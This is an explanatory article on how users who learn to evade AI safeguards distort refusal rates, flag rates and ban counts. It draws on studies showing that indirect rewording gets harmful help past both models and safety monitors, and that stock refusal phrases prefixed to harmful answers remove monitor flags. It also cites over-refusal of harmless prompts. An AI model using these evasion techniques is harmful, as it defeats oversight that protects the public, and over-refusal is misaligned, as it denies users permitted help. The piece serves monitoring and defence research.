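# How users learning to evade safeguards corrupts the statistics used to monitor deployed AI

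## What do refusal rates and flag rates count?

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards to keep people from using them for harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Companies count how often a model declines a request, a filter flags a conversation, or an account is closed. They publish a few of these totals and watch others internally. A falling total doesn't necessarily mean that misuse is falling, because the totals also change when people who have been stopped reword their requests, open a second account, or go elsewhere.

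The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines to answer. The flag rate is the share of requests or conversations that a monitor marks as likely misuse. A monitor is a classifier, separate from the model's own refusals, that reads requests, answers or the model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output). Neither rate measures how much harmful use there is, as following one request through a real system shows.

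### From a request to a ban

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for help with a virus experiment that keeps failing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes what can happen next. A fast classifier scans the messages only to determine whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation passes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that classifies the response by threat category and blocks high-risk responses. The main model may also refuse on its own, because OpenAI trained it to. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's activations as it writes and can pause the text partway through, and a separate check then decides whether to block the answer. An account that reaches a set risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, in certain cases a manual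 one, and may eventually be suspended or banned.

| Stage | Count it produces | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier scans the messages | Topic flags | A conversation about a sensitive subject, harmful or not |
| Model answers or refuses | Refusals | One declined request |
| Slower monitor reads the answer | Misuse flags and blocks | One answer in a high-risk category |
| Automated or human review | Cases reviewed | One account |
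| Enforcement | Bans | One account, which may not be one person |

Refusal rates and flag rates measure different things. A topic flag shows only that a request concerns a subject such as biology, so a nursing student's homework can trigger it. A flag also doesn't always lead to a refusal. Classifiers check every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and according to Anthropic's support pages, most of the requests they block can still get an answer from a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic put the trigger rate at under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain one request or many, so the rate per request can be very different.

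The stages also affect one another. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, so earlier flags can raise the refusal rate even if the user's requests stay the same.

Outsiders see ban counts more often than any other count, and ban counts are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the last six months of 2024. Its successor, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), reported 690,000 in its August 2025 edition, 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 in its January 2026 edition, and most recently 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. More users, better detection or a drive against fake accounts could each produce a nearly eightfold rise in half a year, so the rise doesn't show that misuse of Claude grew by that much. The reasons for a ban listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings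 and appeals* include opening an account from an unsupported location, which is unrelated to what the user asked the model. One person can also account for several bans by opening new accounts, which OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, tells them to prevent blocked users from doing.

The appeal figures don't show how many bans were mistakes, either. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. But there were nearly thirty times as many bans as appeals, and people who never appealed may have broken the rules, not cared about the ban, or already switched to a new account.

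### The arithmetic of a flag

To distinguish the basic rates, suppose that a chatbot receives 10,000 requests in a day and that 100 of them are harmful.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful, whether or not anything detected it. Here it is 100 of 10,000 requests, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. The model may have refused some of the 20 harmful requests that were not flagged. Those it answered are missed harmful answers.

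The flag rate follows from three of these quantities:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

With the numbers above, that is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0278, or 2.78%.

Only the left side is visible in the company's logs. The logs give the bottom row of the table, 278 flags and 9,722 non-flags, and someone has to estimate everything above it by other means. One equation with three unknowns has many solutions. If the company somehow knew recall and the false positive rate for today's traffic, it could turn the equation round:

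prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This gives the correct 1%, but only if the company knows the false positive rate accurately. If it believes the rate is 2.5% when it is really 2%, the same 278 flags imply a prevalence of 0.36%, about a third of the true value. When harm is rare, most flags come from harmless requests, so a small error in the assumed false positive rate causes a large error in the estimated prevalence.

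For the same reason, a flag rate can drop steeply with no change in misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier to allow more everyday medical and educational questions, then retrained it. In testing, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the invented monitor's false positive rate fell by 85%, from 2% to 0.3%, the day's flags would drop from 278 to about 110, even though the monitor still received 100 harmful requests and caught 80 of them. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model, so a user who switches from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 can raise the flag rate while asking the same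 questions.

Companies measure recall on test sets. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for the fast topic classifier, and a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 for the slower monitor behind it. If the topic classifier catches harmful biology as often as it catches biology in general, the two together would have a recall of about 0.80, so the invented table uses that figure. Live recall could well be higher, because OpenAI tested the slower monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards) that an earlier version had missed. It could also be lower if users have since found approaches that the test didn't include.

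Precision on a test set is an even worse guide to precision on live traffic, because precision depends on how much of the material is harmful. In the table, raising prevalence from 1% to 10% without changing the monitor increases precision from 29% to 82%.

A refusal rate likewise combines harmful requests that the model rightly refuses with harmless ones that it refuses by mistake. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.16%. Many of these models are small and far behind the current leaders, but a refusal rate combines both kinds of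 refusal whatever the model's size. When the great majority of requests are harmless, a deployed model's refusal rate mostly reflects how often it refuses harmless requests.

### Live traffic and fixed lists

Those live rates depend on the requests users send. Evaluators can also send a model the same list of prompts repeatedly and record how many it refuses. Users cannot affect that number, because none of the prompts come from them.

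In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models every two weeks to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic, Israel's image in the world, rose from 20% to 60%. The prompts were the same, so users rewording their requests can't explain the jump. Either the model's behaviour had changed or the jump was chance. Chance is plausible because the researchers collected no more than ten articles per topic, so the jump involves only a few pages, and GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent results on 5.55% of pages over the whole study. When refusals about abortion also appeared to rise, the researchers got much better evidence than a single pass provides by rerunning one of the affected pages 100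 times, which produced 88 explicit refusals and 12 evasive answers.

Even on a fixed list of requests, refusals can be unrelated to harm. The stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals in the study was the length of the text.

Fixed lists can also produce numbers that look alarming out of context. OpenAI tested its models on adversarial prompts written by other AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%. The attacking models had built the prompts to beat earlier models, and the test ran without the monitors that protect the public product, so the 5.8% does not show that Sol gave dangerous biology to nearly everyone who asked. OpenAI says the results do not represent real traffic. The comparison is good evidence that the model became harder to trick, but it does not measure how many people try. Developers can also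 train a model to do well on a fixed list, which is presumably why OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training.

### Why the traffic changes

A live rate can change because the company altered the model or the monitor, or because the requests changed. If the requests changed, the reason they changed matters a great deal.

Statisticians use "distribution shift" for a change in the data that a system receives. Much of it has ordinary causes. Exams bring in students with biology questions, a new coding product brings in programmers whose security work looks a bit like hacking, and a price cut brings in people who have never used a chatbot before. Prevalence and the false positive rate may both drift, but not because users are trying to look harmless to a classifier. A company can largely correct for this drift by comparing this May with last May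 or by labeling a fresh batch of conversations.

Reactive distribution shift is a change in the incoming data that people cause by responding to the deployed system. For example, someone may reword a request after a refusal, or because they expect one. People with nothing to hide also react. A pharmacist who has run into the filter twice may stop asking about toxic doses, which lowers the flag rate even though there was never any misuse. Sometimes the company prompts the reaction. OpenAI may prompt a flagged user to apply to one of its trusted access programmes, where vetted researchers work under looser restrictions. If the application succeeds, the user's requests stop triggering some of the usual blocks. Reactive shift is harder to correct for than other kinds of shift because each correction to the monitor gives people something new to respond to, and those who most want a harmful answer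 have the most reason to keep looking for what the monitor misses.

A safeguard's counts depend on how people respond to it. When a monitor goes live, some would-be misusers leave, which lowers prevalence. Others stay and reword their requests, which lowers recall. Harmless users learn to avoid subjects that get flagged, which lowers the false positive rate. All three changes lower the flag rate, and the logs show only their combined effect. The company would welcome the first and third changes, but the second means that the monitor is failing. The flag rate can even fall while harmful use rises.

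When OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical threats to its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it reported a 98.7% success rate on risky prompts. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) describes this as the share of prompts that the models declined, while CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes it as the share that the monitor blocked, which shows how easily the two counts are confused. Both articles report that OpenAI acknowledged the test did not account for users who try a new prompt after a block, and that it would continue to rely on human monitoring. The 98.7% therefore covers first attempts and does not measure how often later ones get through.

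## Does softer wording get past both the model and its monitors?

When a model answers a reworded harmful request, the misuse still appears in the flag rate if a monitor catches it. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that, with softer wording, the model answered far more often and the monitors flagged far less often, so many harmful answers appeared in neither the refusal count nor the flag count.

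Karne objects that the usual recall tests include many requests the model would have refused anyway, and that a monitor matters only for requests the model would answer. This is slightly too strict for companies that also use flags to find accounts to ban, since a flag on a refused request still helps them. But measuring recall only on requests the model would answer is the right test of whether harmful answers reach users unnoticed.

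### One request, three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it outright. One version was the original, and a language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Two models then checked that all three versions asked for the same thing at the same level of detail, and 242 of the 647 requests needed more than one attempt.

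Two human annotators also checked 100 of the sets. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had much more trouble telling direct from blunt, and reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The difference between indirect wording and the other two is therefore well supported, but the difference between direct and blunt is less certain.

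Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave usable help. The model answered 12 requests (1.9%) when they were blunt, 71 (11.0%) when direct and 340 (52.6%) when indirect. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 27 when they were blunt and 482 when indirect.

Counting a request as "answered" if it succeeded at least once in eight tries is generous. If every answered request had succeeded exactly once, only 6.6% of the responses to indirect requests would have been harmful help, so the chance of success on a single try is between 6.6% and 52.6%. For blunt requests, it is between 0.2% and 1.9%. The 28-fold difference may not hold for single tries, but even in the least favourable case, indirect requests would succeed more than three times as often as blunt ones.

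To check whether the softer requests were milder and the model was right to answer them, Karne had two automated graders judge each answer against the original request instead of the reworded one. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. The human annotators were harsher. One rated 194 of 200 such answers harmful, and the other labelled 198 and rated them all harmful.

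### What the monitors flagged

Karne gave the same requests to four open-weight text monitors that read only the request. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The last column of the table shows how many of the 344 newly answered requests each monitor did not flag.

| Monitor | Flag rate: indirect | Flag rate: direct | Flag rate: blunt | Recall on refused requests (indirect) | Recall on answered requests (indirect) | Passed, of 344 |
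|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

As the wording became blunter, every monitor flagged more requests and the model answered fewer. Every monitor also caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. For gpt-oss-safeguard, this gap looks small only at the indirect level. On direct requests, it caught 78% of the refused ones and 39% of the answered ones. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

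The refused and answered groups contain different requests, so the model might have answered the less serious ones while the monitors flagged the more serious ones. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four monitors taken together caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Differences in seriousness within a category could still explain part of the gap.

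A looser threshold catches more of the requests but also raises more false alarms. When WildGuard was allowed to flag 10% of harmless chats instead of 1%, it let through only 39 of the 344 requests. On the invented day in the previous section, with 9,900 harmless requests, the looser threshold would raise 990 false alarms instead of 99.

Recall at a 1% false positive rate can also change a lot depending on which harmless chats the tester uses to set the threshold. The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildGuard let through 258 of the 344 requests instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard let through 330 instead of 245.

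It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to commercial systems. The requests were single English messages from test sets, and the experiment doesn't show whether real users reword requests this way. Karne did not test any of the monitors that OpenAI or Anthropic run on their own products. Karne also dropped 29 requests, mostly about biology, because the rewriting model declined them. The experiment is therefore least informative about biology, where both companies run specialised classifiers.

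### Why a high AUROC hides the gap

Researchers often summarise a classifier with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A monitor's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, yet at its 1% threshold it missed 46% of them, and 53% of those the model answered.

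Both figures can be true because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a deployed monitor has to use one. Suppose a harmful request outscores 97% of the 10,000 harmless chats. It contributes an excellent 0.97 to the AUROC. But 300 harmless chats score higher, and the threshold allows the monitor to flag only 100 of them, so it doesn't flag the request. AUROC also pools the requests the model would refuse with those it would answer, so strong results on the first group can hide weak results on the second.

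### Bluntness read as harm

Karne argues that this happens because both the model and the monitors treat explicit wording as evidence of harm. To test this in the model, Karne compared its average activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from another dataset, and used the difference to measure how harmful a request appears in the model's activations. One unit is the standard deviation among the harmless chats. Across the three levels, the requests that Gemma answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 units, and those it refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9. The 344 newly answered requests scored an average of 3.8 units lower in the softer version than in the blunt one, although both versions asked for the same thing.

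A threshold that flags 1% of harmless chats falls at 2.1 units, between the two groups. A monitor that uses this scale will therefore tend to flag requests the model refuses and pass those it answers. Latent Guard, which works this way, passed 261 of the 344 requests. Two probes (small classifiers trained on the model's activations) passed 259 and 270.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) reports a similar weakness in probes that read a prompt at its final token, the last word or word fragment. These probes catch plainly harmful prompts but miss many jailbreaks, even though signs of harm often appear earlier in the text. Reading the whole prompt may help with jailbreaks, but one of Karne's probes did this and still caught only 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

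The most direct evidence comes from changing a monitor's activations without changing the text it reads. Karne measured the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the activations on indirect requests that the model had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 91% with half of that difference and to 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Adding a difference measured only on harmless chats, rewritten at the same three levels, still raised the share to 96%, so explicitness alone seems to change the verdict. The result covers one monitor and one kind of intervention, and Karne treats it as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

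In one small study, people usually recognised the harm in softened requests that text monitors mostly missed, which suggests the requests weren't just ambiguous. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) used a simulated kitchen robot and ordinary tasks requested for harmful reasons. Three of the text monitors from the first study flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions when the reason was blunt and 0% to 6% when it was only implied. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases, though they also saw harm in 10% of the harmless ones. The study covers only five tasks and 51 reasons, and it shares an author and its monitors with the first, so it is more an extension than an independent replication.

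### Adding a second monitor

Companies often run several monitors, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together let through 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 153.

Most of that gain came from allowing more false alarms. The pair flagged 1.8% of harmless chats, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through only 116 requests when allowed the same false-alarm rate. When Karne limited the pair to flagging 1% of harmless chats in total, it let through 163 requests, slightly more than the best single monitor. All seven monitors together let through 184 under the same 1% limit.

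Overlapping misses explain only part of this. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were unrelated. But at the shared 1% limit, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard would still have passed 149 requests if their misses were unrelated, only four fewer than the best single monitor. The larger obstacle is the shared allowance of false alarms, which forces each monitor to flag less. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also found that safeguards don't fail independently, and traced much of the overlap to some harmful behaviours being easier to get out of a model than others.

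### Retraining and its price

Retraining worked better. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the other 197, resetting each version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts. The last column covers harmless requests that contain words associated with harm, such as a programmer's question about killing a process.

| Added training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives: harmless, indirect wording | False positives: harmless, harm-related words |
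|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm-related words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The monitor in the third row learned to treat indirectness itself as a warning sign, because systematically softened wording appeared only in the harmful requests in its training data. Adding softened harmless requests mostly fixed this. Karne tried another common remedy, adding safe requests that resemble harmful ones, on the monitor trained on the original wordings. That monitor's recall fell to 4%, apparently because those safe requests were themselves indirect.

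The gain from 24% to 89% also exaggerates the method's benefit, because the same process produced the training and test rewrites. On 24 other sets of harmful requests, average recall rose from 44% to 55%. Llama Guard 3 also improved from 5% to 90% on the indirect requests, but its false positive rate on harmless requests with harm-related words rose from 1.6% to 30%. The penalty and the extra harmless examples reduced that rate to 13%.

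### Monitors that read the answer

Karne's monitors saw only the request, but wording also affects monitors that read the answer, as OpenAI's slower one does. These monitors should have more evidence of harm, since a harmful answer may be explicit even when the request was not. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword answers without changing their meaning, then gave the reworded answers to six open-weight monitors. Depending on the monitor, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe were rated safe in at least one rewording. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe changed to unsafe.

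This asymmetry matters for the counts because rewording removes flags from answers much more readily than it adds them. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the same small model wrote the rewordings and checked their meaning, and because several are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers fell into the unsafe group. Training the monitors to score all versions of an answer alike cut unsafe-to-safe changes to roughly 7% to 10% on average.

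Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that some monitors use a more specific shortcut, treating a refusal-like phrase as a sign that the whole answer is safe even when harmful content follows. The researchers added stock refusal phrases to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such phrases removed WildGuard's flag from 37.7% of all the harmful answers in the test, more than half of those it had originally caught. Neutral sentences in the same position removed it from only 0.7%.

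The training data is probably the cause. WildGuard's training set contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, and half of them are refusals. None of those refusals is labelled "harmful", so the monitor had no training example of an answer that both refused and did harm. Two monitors trained on more varied safe answers were barely more sensitive to refusal phrases than to neutral ones. The larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were also only slightly more sensitive to refusal phrases, at about 6% against 4%. In seven monitors, switching off a small share of the internal components cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%.

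This shortcut can distort the refusal rate as well as the flag rate. WildGuard also labels whether an answer is a refusal, and at least one of the three phrases led it to relabel 52% of the harmful answers as refusals. A company that relied on WildGuard for both statistics could record fewer flags and more refusals while the harmful content stayed the same. But Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases themselves and did not measure how often deployed models produce such mixed answers.

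### Conversations that end without a refusal

Refusal counts can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. Some models can end a conversation, and Anthropic has given Claude Opus 4 a tool to do this as a last resort. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models several ways to leave and tested them on 1,630 prompts, most of them harmful. Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal rate of two small Qwen models but tended to raise the rate at which the models left. With jailbreaks, the models left without refusing in up to an estimated 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% without them.

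The 34% is an approximation. A model that leaves may write nothing else, so the researchers couldn't observe whether it would also have refused. They measured the rates of leaving and refusing separately and multiplied them for each prompt, which assumes that the two are unrelated. The results also varied a great deal depending on how the model was able to leave. Leaving is not a reliable sign of misuse, because in other tests one of the two models also left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake.

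## How can refusals and flags fall while harmful use rises?

If indirect wording makes the model answer more often and the monitor flag less often, users can get more harmful help just by rewording their requests, while the company's statistics improve. The illustration below shows how large the effect can be. The traffic is invented, but Karne measured the rates with the Gemma model and the monitor Llama Guard 3.

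### Two months with the same number of harmful requests

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its monitor flags 1% of the other 990,000. In January, 10% of the harmful requests are indirect and the rest are blunt. By February, users have noticed that blunt requests fail, and 70% of the harmful requests are indirect. Everything else stays the same.

| | Rate | January | February |
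|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful requests | | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Indirect harmful requests | | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Flags on blunt requests | 94% | 8,460 | 2,820 |
| Flags on indirect requests | 15% | 150 | 1,050 |
| Flags on harmless requests | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| All flags | | 18,510 | 13,770 |
| Blunt requests answered | 12 of 647 | 167 | 56 |
| Indirect requests answered | 340 of 647 | 526 | 3,679 |
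| Answered blunt requests without a flag | 50% | 83 | 28 |
| Answered indirect requests without a flag | 96% | 504 | 3,531 |
| Missed harmful answers | | about 590 | about 3,560 |

Flags fall by a quarter and missed harmful answers rise sixfold. Refusals also fall, from about 9,310 in January to 6,270 in February, if every harmful request that the model doesn't answer counts as a refusal.

Flags could fall even if harmful requests increased. With February's mix of wording, the monitor would produce 18,510 flags again only if the company received more than 22,000 harmful requests, over twice as many as in January.

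The counts of missed answers are too high for requests sent only once, because Karne counted a request as answered if any of eight attempts succeeded. If every answered request had succeeded only once in eight attempts, missed harmful answers would rise from about 75 to 445, still a sixfold increase. If the eight attempts inflated only the indirect rate, the increase would be about threefold.

Of the four text monitors that Karne tested, Llama Guard 3 is also the most sensitive to wording. The same calculation with the other three gives smaller drops in flags.

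| Monitor | Flags, January | Flags, February | Change | Missed answers, January | Missed answers, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 18,510 | 13,770 | −26% | 590 | 3,560 |
| Qwen3Guard | 19,210 | 15,670 | −18% | 430 | 2,740 |
| WildGuard | 19,350 | 16,650 | −14% | 320 | 1,960 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 17,330 | 16,310 | −6% | 330 | 1,690 |

With gpt-oss-safeguard, flags fall by 6%, which the company could easily dismiss as ordinary variation, while missed harmful answers rise fivefold. A steady flag count is therefore not much more reassuring than a falling one.

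### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard correction, from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), is the same formula for prevalence as in the first section.

Each harmful request that takes the place of a harmless one raises the expected number of flags by recall minus the false positive rate, so the formula divides the excess flags by that difference:

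prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In January the monitor flags 8,610 of the 10,000 harmful requests, so recall is 86.1%. The correction gives (1.851% − 1%) / (86.1% − 1%) = 1%, which is the true prevalence. In February recall is 38.7%, but the company doesn't know that. If it uses January's recall, it gets (1.377% − 1%) / (86.1% − 1%) = 0.44% and concludes that misuse has more than halved, when the true prevalence is still 1%.

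The formula needs error rates that hold for the people it is applied to. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, call such rates "transportable" and suggest that the lack of good information about them may be the largest barrier to using the method. They apply it to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. But a virus doesn't change because a clinic starts testing for it, so the clinic can at least hope that last year's error rates still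 hold.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, examined the Rogan–Gladen correction for language models that grade other models' answers. In a simulation, they kept the true accuracy of the graded answers at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration set (the human-labelled examples used to measure the grader's errors) from 25% to 75%. Of the estimates compared, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. This is an advantage for a company whose number of misusers goes up and down. But the simulation held the grader's error rates fixed, and those rates change when users reword their requests to evade safeguards.

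Lee and colleagues also discuss letting the error rates depend on features such as length or style. In the illustration, the company would use one recall for blunt requests and another for indirect ones. It would then need to know how many harmful requests were indirect, including those nobody flagged, which is as hard to find out as prevalence.

Switching to a different method doesn't solve the problem either. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) distinguishes two assumptions that methods for estimating prevalence can make. Some methods, including Rogan–Gladen, assume that harmful items keep getting the same scores from the classifier. Others assume that an item with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. In January, 46.5% of flagged requests and 0.14% of unflagged ones are harmful. Applying those percentages to February's flags gives a prevalence of 0.78%. This estimate is closer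 to the truth, mainly because it carries over so much of January's result, but it still shows a fall that didn't happen.

Even with an up-to-date recall, the correction is less precise in February. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose the company believes its false positive rate is 1.1% when it is actually 1%. In January, this mistake would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.88%. In February, with the correct recall, the same mistake would lower it to 0.74%.

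Sometimes the correction gives an impossible answer, which at least shows the company that something is wrong. If the company assumed a 2% false positive rate, its estimate of February's prevalence would be negative. Edwards and colleagues explain that such results mean the assumed error rates can't be right for this population. Rewording alone doesn't produce an impossible answer. As long as the monitor flags harmful requests at least as often as harmless ones, the flag rate can't drop below the true false positive rate, so the estimate can't be negative and looks believable.

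In the extreme case, a monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check on a food-ordering chatbot. The check marked none of 100 test conversations as failures, though human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flag rate is zero, the correction returns zero or less whatever the recall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a near-zero rate from such a check does not show how common the problem is. The defects were ordering mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse.

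### Other explanations for the same fall

Flags might fall from 18,510 to 13,770 for reasons other than rewording. Each change in the table below would by itself produce February's flag count, except growth in harmless traffic, which would produce February's flag rate of 1.38%.

| Explanation | Change needed | Missed harmful answers | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Indirect share of harmful requests rises from 10% to 70% | 3,560 | Reviewers find more harmful requests among the unflagged ones |
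| Deterrence | About 5,500 harmful requests stop | 260 | Reviewers find fewer, and other services see no increase |
| Displacement | The same 5,500 go to other services | 260 here, unknown elsewhere | Reviewers find fewer, but other services see an increase |
| Changed monitor | False positive rate falls from 1% to 0.52% | 590 | Old and new monitors flag different numbers of the same stored requests |
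| More harmless traffic | Harmless requests grow from 990,000 to 2.25 million | 590 | The flag rate falls while the number of flags rises |

The last two explanations are the easiest to check. In the harmless-traffic case, the monitor would produce about 31,000 flags, far more than in January, so the company only has to look at the number of flags as well as the rate. To check whether a changed monitor caused the drop, it can run both versions on the same set of past requests. It also has to consider whether the model changed, because if the model refuses more, a monitor that reads its answers will have less to flag, and the drop is good news.

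Changes to the product can matter just as much. The check that Zhang and colleagues studied failed 121 of 381 conversations in an earlier set from the ordering chatbot, and none of 220 in a later set. In all 121, the chatbot hadn't responded at all, and the check was never connected to the scores for the quality of its answers. The drop from 32% to zero therefore shows that the chatbot had stopped hanging, but not that its answers had improved.

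To tell whether users are rewording harmful requests or giving up, analysts need evidence from the requests that the monitor did not flag. In January, about one unflagged request in 700 is harmful. That rises to one in 160 if users reword and falls to one in 1,600 if they give up, although the flag count is the same in both cases. Reviewers could see this difference in a random sample of unflagged requests, but at such low rates they would have to read a great many conversations.

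A prevalence estimate from such a sample would also let the company calculate its live recall. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) defines recall for social media as the number of violations a platform acted on, divided by the total number of posts times prevalence. For February, that is 3,870 correctly flagged requests divided by 10,000 harmful requests, or 38.7%, which would show the company that its monitor had deteriorated. Wei and colleagues write that, as far as they knew, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures.

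Several of these changes can happen together. Suppose a new monitor drives away half the people making harmful requests, and the rest reword their requests as they did in February. Flags fall to about 11,800, and the company can truthfully say that it halved the number of harmful requests. But missed harmful answers rise to about 1,780, three times January's figure.

### Misuse that moves elsewhere

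A company can't tell from its own logs whether people have given up on harmful use or moved it elsewhere, because in both cases the requests stop. The difference matters a lot to everyone else, because someone who switches to another company's chatbot, or to a downloadable model that runs on their own computer, may do as much harm as before.

OpenAI's threat reports contain some direct evidence that people who misuse its models also use others. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says that the company was increasingly finding actors who appeared to use several AI models. One was an influence operation, probably Russian in origin, that had returned after earlier enforcement. It used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. The February 2026 edition adds that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and that actors may use different models at different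 stages of their work.

These cases show that misuse can move between services, but they don't show how often safeguards are the reason, since someone may use a second model because it makes better videos. The sample also favors groups that return. OpenAI can describe the Russian operation because it came back to ChatGPT, but a group that left for good after a ban would not appear in a later report.

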